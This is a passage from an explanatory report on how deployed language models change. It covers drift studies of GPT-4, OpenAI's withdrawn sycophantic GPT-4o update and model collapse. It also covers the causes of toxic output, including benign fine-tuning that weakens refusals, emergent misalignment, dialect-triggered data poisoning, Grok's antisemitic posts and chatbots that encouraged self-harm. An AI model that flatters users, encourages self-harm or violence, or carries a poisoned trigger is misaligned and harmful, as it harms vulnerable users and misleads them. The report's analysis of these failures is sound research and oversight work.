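The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on one task, judging whether a number is prime, fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported these figures as a sign that the model was getting dumber.

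Every number in that first test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%, though neither can distinguish primes from composites. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that fine-tuning had changed how the model answered, and that the original paper contained no evidence of lost ability.

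Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what guessing would score, and the June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. The March version did better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because the composite numbers were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30.

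The revised test still can't show whether GPT-4 had lost ability or was only responding differently to the prompt. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, so the June version was evidently leaving out the steps. To test ability, the researchers would have had to try other prompts until the model wrote out its reasoning again. In both cases, a company whose software relied on the old prompt would have received wrong answers.

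GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a clearer case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had enough evidence of the problem to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

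The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on the standard measures, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. The user trial could even have made a flattering model look better, since it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause the problem.

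This is good evidence that an update can cause a harmful change in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither account estimates how many people acted on bad advice in those few days, so the harm remains unmeasured. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix, because flattery is a problem across the industry and fixing it probably requires changes to how developers train models.

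### How often deployed models change

A provider can alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by editing the system prompt or a safety filter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

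Chauvin and colleagues also built a cheap way to detect changes in a model from outside. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers compare averages over many requests. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, something has changed. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for asking it 100 algebra questions each time.

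The researchers used this method on 189 model services from ten providers, checking them hourly for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Adding up the time they watched each of those gives 6.9 years, so if changes occur independently, the true rate is probably below

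$$\frac{3}{6.9} \approx 0.43 \text{ changes per service per year}.$$

No provider confirmed a change. Two that the researchers contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't show whether users would notice any difference. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the services on one large marketplace.

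Users often can't tell from developers' documentation whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers publish about the models they serve. All nine use version names, but only five document a name that always refers to the same version, and only four describe how behaviour changes between versions. None of the seven with a consumer chatbot says exactly which version the chatbot is running. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases over 19 months.

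The nine also gave outsiders no way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the developer's safety report. One person did the scoring and a colleague checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. But a buyer who relies on a published safety test is clearly taking the developer's word that the test applies to the product on sale.

### How to tell an update from chance

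An operator that builds on someone else's model should use a pinned version, meaning one that the provider promises to keep fixed. It can then test a new version while customers keep using the old one. Providers eventually retire pinned versions, so operators need to know the retirement date and leave time for testing. Abraham and Bucknall note, for example, that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026. An operator that can't pin a version should at least save the old answers, because it may be unable to reproduce them.

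The operator can test an update by giving both versions of the model the fixed questions it keeps for monitoring, with the same system prompt and settings. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends writing down the rules that an application depends on, such as "JSON outputs must be valid" (JSON is a common data format), and automatically blocking any update that breaks one. The GPT-4o case suggests testing the model's manner too. For example, a tester could present the same poor business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare how much praise each receives.

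*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)].$$

Here, $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. $D$ is the share of requests for which the two versions do different things. If both versions answer, that counts as doing the same thing even if one answer is right and the other is wrong, so someone also has to grade the answers.

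Two runs of the same version can disagree too, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Even with that setting turned down, results can vary with the hardware and with the other requests a server is handling. If a model declines a certain request 10% of the time, two runs will differ on it in

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of cases. The operator should therefore run the test twice on the old version first, to see how much disagreement is normal.

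For graded answers, the number needed from each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new accuracy. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 90% to 85%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680.$$

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% would require about 3,800 answers from each version. Asking 68 questions ten times each produces 680 answers, which is enough to show whether accuracy on those 68 questions has changed. Those answers are much weaker evidence about the other questions that customers ask, so it is usually better to use the same effort to ask more different questions.

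### Why training on a model's own output loses variety

A model's output can also return as training data, a kind of feedback loop that the EU's AI Act mentions. If this happens repeatedly, each model learns partly from text that an earlier model wrote, which can lead to a loss of variety and accuracy called model collapse.

A very simple model shows how this works. It learns a normal distribution, or bell curve, from 100 measurements by calculating their mean and variance (how spread out they are). It then generates 100 new numbers from the fitted curve. A second model learns only from those numbers and generates 100 more for a third, and so on.

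The standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is slightly too small on average, because measurements lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. With $n$ measurements, its expected value is $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, point out. With 100 measurements, each generation therefore loses 1%, and after 100 generations

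$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

or 37% of the variance is left. This is an average over many repetitions, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. In a typical run, only about 13% would be left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. But Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero, because random errors multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. The shrinkage is slow when there is plenty of data. Even with the uncorrected estimate, 10,000 measurements per generation would leave an average of 99% of the variance after 100 generations.

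Words disappear in a similar way. If a word happens to be missing from one generation's text, a model that only counts words can never produce it again. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations if it occurs once in the original text, and about an 82% chance if it occurs ten times. A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. Rare names, minority dialects and unusual facts are therefore at risk long before common ones.

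Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, a model's output barely resembles the original data. To test the effect, they fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When later models were trained on none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Later models also wrote some text that the first would never have produced, so they introduced new errors as well as losing variety.

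When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, performance fell only slightly. The bell curve shows why a small share can help so much. If 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original distribution, the expected variance no longer falls towards zero. It levels off at a minimum of about

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 91\%$$

of its original value.

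### Whether keeping the original data is enough

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't throw away their old data when new text appears. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose with each generation when each model learned only from the previous model's stories, but it stayed level or fell when each model learned from the original stories and everything generated since.

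The second series also had more data, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore made the purely generated dataset just as large. The error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories evidently had an effect of its own.

They also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If $c$ is the error that one generation adds, replacing the data each time gives an error of $nc$ after $n$ generations, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new generation makes up a smaller part of the total, and the error stays below

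$$c\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64c.$$

Even when the damage is limited, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test with pictures of faces, the error continued to rise slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. The children's stories are also an odd stand-in for human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the originals.

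The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because they reserve the word for errors that keep growing. Schaeffer, who worked on both papers, argues that the most alarming predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data. He and his colleagues still regard the loss of rare material as a real threat.

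### Realistic mixtures and filtered text

Developers who use AI-written text on purpose usually mix it with web pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights to compare such mixtures. They used two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased, and new "textbooks" that it had written.

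| Training data | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster on large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The web pages were unfiltered, so some of the gain from rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad text. The experiment shows that a moderate amount of synthetic text can help a model, but it covered only one generation, so it doesn't show what happens when successive models are trained on one another's output.

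*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models with up to 12 billion weights stayed within 3% of their normal performance when up to 20% of the data was synthetic, even without filtering. Larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller ones. Kang and colleagues instead found that high shares of synthetic text became less attractive as models grew. The two studies used different data and measures, so neither gives a safe percentage for a leading model.

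Filtering can help if the filter adds information that the model lacks. Computer code is the easiest case, because a developer can run it and discard whatever fails. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) finds that checks of this kind track correctness, while a model's review of its own code doesn't. The error that led a model to write an unsafe function may well lead it to approve that function too. History essays have no equivalent test. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) says that nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated how well filtering prevents collapse.

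### What current models show about the predictions

Synthetic text is now a normal part of training. It made up more than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining stage. Kang and colleagues describe its use in pretraining Microsoft's Phi models, and OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models". *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) cites NVIDIA's account of using invented personas to train its Nemotron models.

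Models trained this way are far more capable than those of 2023. This is strong evidence against the press prediction, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that even small quantities of AI-written text eventually poison a model. Some papers still repeat the idea. For example, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* calls collapse "highly sensitive to even minimal synthetic fractions".

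The success of these models is much weaker evidence against Shumailov and colleagues' warning, which was about indiscriminate use of synthetic text. Developers choose and filter the synthetic text they use and combine it with a great deal of human writing. Nobody has trained a leading model mostly on unfiltered output from its predecessors, and no developer has a reason to.

A model can also lose rare knowledge and still have good average scores. Suppose 1% of a test concerns rare subjects, and a new model's error rate on them doubles from 10% to 20%. The overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small for almost any test to detect. With a separate test on rare subjects, about 200 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the sample-size formula above.

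## Finding out why a model produces toxic output

A toxic answer can have several causes at once, such as abusive web pages in the pretraining data and a badly worded system prompt. It makes sense to start with the causes that are quickest to test and reverse. An operator can change a system prompt in minutes, but removing text from the pretraining data means training the model again.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
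|---|---|---|
| System prompt or product settings | Repeat the request with the previous settings | The abuse stops |
| The request or the conversation | Reword the request, or send it in a new conversation | The abuse stops |
| Post-training or later fine-tuning | Send the same input to the version from before that training | The earlier version answers acceptably |
| Pretraining text | Give the model from before post-training some neutral text to continue | It produces abuse too |

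Operators need to repeat each test, because a model may give an abusive answer on one try and a harmless one on the next. Causes can also combine. If removing either an instruction or a provocative message on its own stops the abuse, both were necessary to produce it.

### System prompts and product settings

The system prompt is part of every conversation, so one bad instruction in it can affect all users at once. The abuse typically starts suddenly, appears in unrelated conversations, and doesn't occur in other products built on the same weights. Disabling a safety filter or adding a feature that feeds public posts to the model can produce a similar pattern.

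A short instruction can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) left a small open model's weights unchanged but gave it an "evil" system prompt, then sent it 2,000 messages that people had typed to other chatbots. A second model rated how evil the answers were, and 822 of them (41%) scored above 50 out of 100.

### The request and the conversation

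Some users have good reasons to ask for toxic text. A novelist may want a bully's dialogue, and a moderator may need a threat translated. Other users try to get around a model's refusals by disguising a request, asking the model to play a character without rules, or persisting over many messages. The conversation log usually shows which of these happened.

Long conversations can cause trouble even without such an attempt. The model's earlier answers become part of its input, so an early concession can influence later ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

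Several tests have found that models' answers get worse as a conversation goes on. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that answers to simulated children often got worse over several turns. Telling the model the child's age improved the answers overall but didn't significantly slow the decline.

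These results don't show that length itself is the cause, and *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) makes the same point about its own similar findings. An investigator could test this by placing the same final request after an equally long but harmless conversation. If the answer is then acceptable, the content of the earlier messages mattered more than their number.

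OpenAI has since worked on the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company reports that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. That figure comes from OpenAI's own tests of the model's answers and doesn't measure what happened to users.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Many companies fine-tune a finished chatbot on their own examples, and this can weaken its refusals even if the examples are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Llama model that refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary examples of following instructions, it answered with a plan, but it still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems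 instead.

The researchers made 138 such fine-tuned versions of eight models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of these rises. Mathematics and medical questions usually had little effect, but mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, so a company can't assume that its own data is safe.

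Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. At the end of the request, a probe built on each original model still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

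The information that a request was harmful was therefore still present, but it led to a refusal less often. This suggests that a developer should repair the link between that information and refusal rather than reteach the model what is harmful. However, a probe shows only what information a model's activity contains, not whether the model uses it.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested one possible protection, removing selected weights from a model before fine-tuning it on harmless data. The harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 88% lower than without the removal in a Llama model, but only 32% lower in the largest model tested.

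### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reported the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, money and other subjects. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly.

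Wang and colleagues attribute this to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice, so training on such advice strengthens the malicious character, which then affects answers on other subjects. They found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", in GPT-4o's internal activity. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

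In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models. After training on subtly harmful advice, the models gave malicious answers to 17–35% of a set of open-ended questions. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects did so less than 1% of the time.

Li, Dai and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions that more closely resembled the fine-tuning data, with resemblance measured from the original model's internal activity. The average correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as code, cut the effect by about half on average. The researchers reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona.

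The two accounts are partly compatible. Directly changing the persona patterns changes a model's answers, which is strong evidence that they can cause malicious behaviour. But a complete change of character should affect all subjects about equally, and Li, Dai and colleagues' results count against that. An investigator who suspects this cause should therefore test questions close to the fine-tuning data as well as unrelated ones.

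It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Vetter and colleagues note that language models wrote all the datasets known to cause the effect. When they fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains and domination, the effect didn't reliably appear, but it did when they turned the same material into AI-written questions and answers. Wang and colleagues also needed a lot of bad data. A mild effect appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code, 75% of the examples had to be bad.

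The effect is also fairly easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1% in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Neither result shows that a little good data would repair other kinds of harmful behaviour.

### Poisoned examples and dialect

An attacker could use fine-tuning to make a model abusive towards one group. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped answers. They mixed these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data so that the dialect could act as a trigger.

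When 200 of about 4,000 examples were poisoned, the toxicity score for prompts in the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in a model with 1 billion weights, and from 5.3 to 35.1 in one with 3 billion. Scores for the same prompts in standard English rose less, to 11.5 in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one. Enough poisoned examples can therefore produce a difference in toxicity between dialects.

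The study's other claims are weaker. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but with 200 poisoned examples and 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one scored 2.4, which is lower than its score without any poison. The larger model's score also fell with four poisoned examples. The paper gives one score for each combination and no margin of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

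Someone investigating a complaint can send the same requests in both dialects and compare the answers. A difference wouldn't prove poisoning, because the larger model already scored 5.3 for the dialect and 0.8 for standard English before the researchers poisoned it. The developer ought to fix such a difference whatever its cause.

### What toxic pretraining text does

Models learn much of their abusive language in pretraining, and the other causes bring it out. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found toxic material in the web text used to train early language models and linked it to the abuse those models produced even without a prompt. Further pretraining on cleaner text reduced the abuse but didn't eliminate it.

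The obvious remedy is to filter toxic pages out, but this may not always be best. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion weights on the same amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below come from prompts about 13 groups of people, and a higher score means more toxic output:

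| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means altering a model's internal activity while it generates text, in this case to make the output less toxic. The model whose training data included 4chan text was more toxic to begin with than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every correction. The researchers think this is because a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else.

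Weak steering raised perplexity on ordinary web text by only about 3% in both models. Strong steering raised it by about 32% in the clean model and 84% in the model trained with toxic text, so the score of 2.6 came with much worse predictions of ordinary text. The toxic text did very little to improve the results of supervised fine-tuning, which most developers use.

Nobody has shown that the result holds for a model of commercial size, and Li, Chen and colleagues say that developers should find the best share of toxic text by experiment. Still, the result weakens the assumption that less toxic training text always means a safer product. That assumption is built into China's standard, which sets a 96% pass mark for training data. A dataset with 10% 4chan text would probably miss that mark.

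It is hard to show that pretraining text caused a particular incident. Pretraining text can explain why a model is able to write a racist joke, but not why a chatbot began telling such jokes on a given day. Testing whether the text was the cause also requires the model as it was before post-training, which most developers of leading models don't release.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

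On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, expressed support for Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the next few days, xAI and its head, Elon Musk, pointed to three different causes.

xAI's first statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), mentioned blocking hate speech and updating the model where its training could be better. Musk then said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, and on 12 July xAI blamed old instructions.

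Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to the software around Grok's language model added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that these stayed active for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

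The timing supports xAI's account, since the posts appeared within a day of the update. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes two earlier incidents also caused by changed instructions: a similar one in May, and one in February, when an engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation.

Users' posts probably mattered too, because an instruction to mirror a post's tone does little harm if the post is polite. This fits both Musk's explanation and the company's.

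The company's claim that the model wasn't at fault is less convincing. A model with robust post-training should refuse to praise Hitler even when an instruction tells it to match a user's tone. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected the model. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer suggests that xAI had quietly begun to release its next model, Grok 4, and would probably have to retrain it, and calls filters and changes to the prompt "Band-Aids". Ringer said this before xAI published its detailed account, but Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok on 4 July, so the instructions may not have been the only recent change.

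The best explanation is that the old instructions triggered the posts and the model's refusals were too weak to stop them. To confirm this, someone would have to run the same model on the same posts with and without the instructions, then try the instructions on a different model. An outsider would need xAI's weights and code. Comparing Grok's behaviour before and after that week wouldn't confirm it, because Musk planned to launch Grok 4 the day after the posts, and either the new model or the new instructions could have ended the problem.

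In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025), members of Congress asked xAI for some of the missing evidence. They asked which checks the company had introduced after the May incident and whether tests before either update had shown any warning signs.

### Sexualised images and the regulators

Grok's next major scandal involved images, so it provides little evidence about why language models write toxic text. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make women and children appear undressed.

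There is no agreed count of the images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate rather than a regulator. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the new year and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women. That category could include legal images, such as someone's own beach photograph.

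Users' requests were the immediate cause, but the product's design let the abuse spread because anyone could make an image with a few words and publish it on the same network. In January, X said it had added measures to prevent such images. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) notes that the promise to stop "undressing" real people covered only places where this is illegal. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available.

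Regulators opened investigations quickly but have been slow to decide them. The UK regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, the case is still open and now focuses on X's duties regarding illegal content. Ofcom has made no findings on those duties. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

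Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user in private.

The European Commission hasn't decided its case either. Vergnolle points out that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and argues that the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding more. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. It could still help where existing law covers only large platforms, but it won't achieve much if cases take this long.

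These images can hurt people more directly than most toxic text does, because publishing a sexual image of a real child or adult immediately violates that person's privacy and dignity. The scale is uncertain, but it is well established that real people were victims.

### What the lawsuits over chatbots allege

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. Two of the best-known cases concern Sewell Setzer III, 14, who used Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, and Adam Raine, 16, who used ChatGPT. Both died by suicide. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Raine complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

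*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. In December, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers add safeguards.

The two teenagers who died had used these chatbots, and both companies later changed their products. Character.AI ended open-ended role play for users under 18. OpenAI's admission about long conversations confirms that safeguards can fail in the way the families describe, which makes that part of their argument more plausible.

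The central allegation, that a chatbot caused or contributed to a death, is much harder to establish. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm, but a court also has to consider what else was happening in that person's life. KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family of one teenager. Companies settle for many reasons, so the settlement doesn't prove fault.

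The bankruptcy that Character.AI announced in October 2026 is not either. The company cited legal and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Harrison Dupré also mentions its trouble earning revenue in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

### What studies show about harm to users

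Moore and colleagues did the most detailed study of conversations that people say harmed them. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users' chat logs and had a language model label each one. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80%.

When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

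This is good evidence that chatbots have produced dangerous text in conversations with vulnerable people. It can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who believed a chatbot had harmed them and left out logs without signs of delusion. It also can't show how much the chatbots contributed. Claims of sentience and declarations of love were more common in long conversations, but they could be either a cause or a result of people talking for longer.

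*DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models 677 conversation histories based on the transcripts of 18 users and found that the models still showed behaviour linked to delusions. It tested only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have come to harm.

Counting suicides among users wouldn't measure the harm either. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would then die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot caused 100 more, the total would rise by only 1%, which researchers could easily miss.

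Chatbots may also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. That result doesn't apply to a general chatbot or a companion that plays a romantic partner, but it means that researchers studying harm have to count benefits too.

Companies could produce better evidence than outsiders can. If a company first introduced a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users, researchers could compare how often people in each half later reported self-harm or sought emergency help. This comparison would measure the safeguard's effect on people, which tests of chatbots' answers cannot do.

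## Measuring how often a model produces toxic output

A toxicity rate is the share of a model's answers that count as toxic in a particular test. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Define what counts as toxic.
2. Choose prompts, which may be ordinary requests or deliberate attempts to provoke abuse.
3. Collect answers, after deciding how many to take per prompt and whether to leave the product's safety filters on.
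4. Score the answers, using people, software or both.
5. Report the rate, along with the range that chance alone could explain.

The tester's choices can change the result by a factor of thousands. Suppose a model gives toxic answers to 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and to 5% of requests designed to provoke it. Its developer could report any of these rates:

| Test | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, one answer each | 0.01% |
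| The same, but the scoring software wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers | About 1% |
| Provocative requests, one answer each | 5% |
| The same, with a filter that stops nine in ten toxic answers | 0.5% |
| Provocative requests, counting each one that gets a toxic answer in 25 tries | 72% |

The last figure assumes that every try carries the same independent 5% risk:

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72.$$

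Definitions of toxicity also vary. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), a model labels each comment as toxic or not, and any personal insult counts as toxic. *CARE* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 9, on which mild insults score 3 and "clearly toxic" comments score 6. A comment calling somebody an idiot is toxic under the first definition, but counts as toxic on the scale only if the tester sets the cutoff low enough.

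### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

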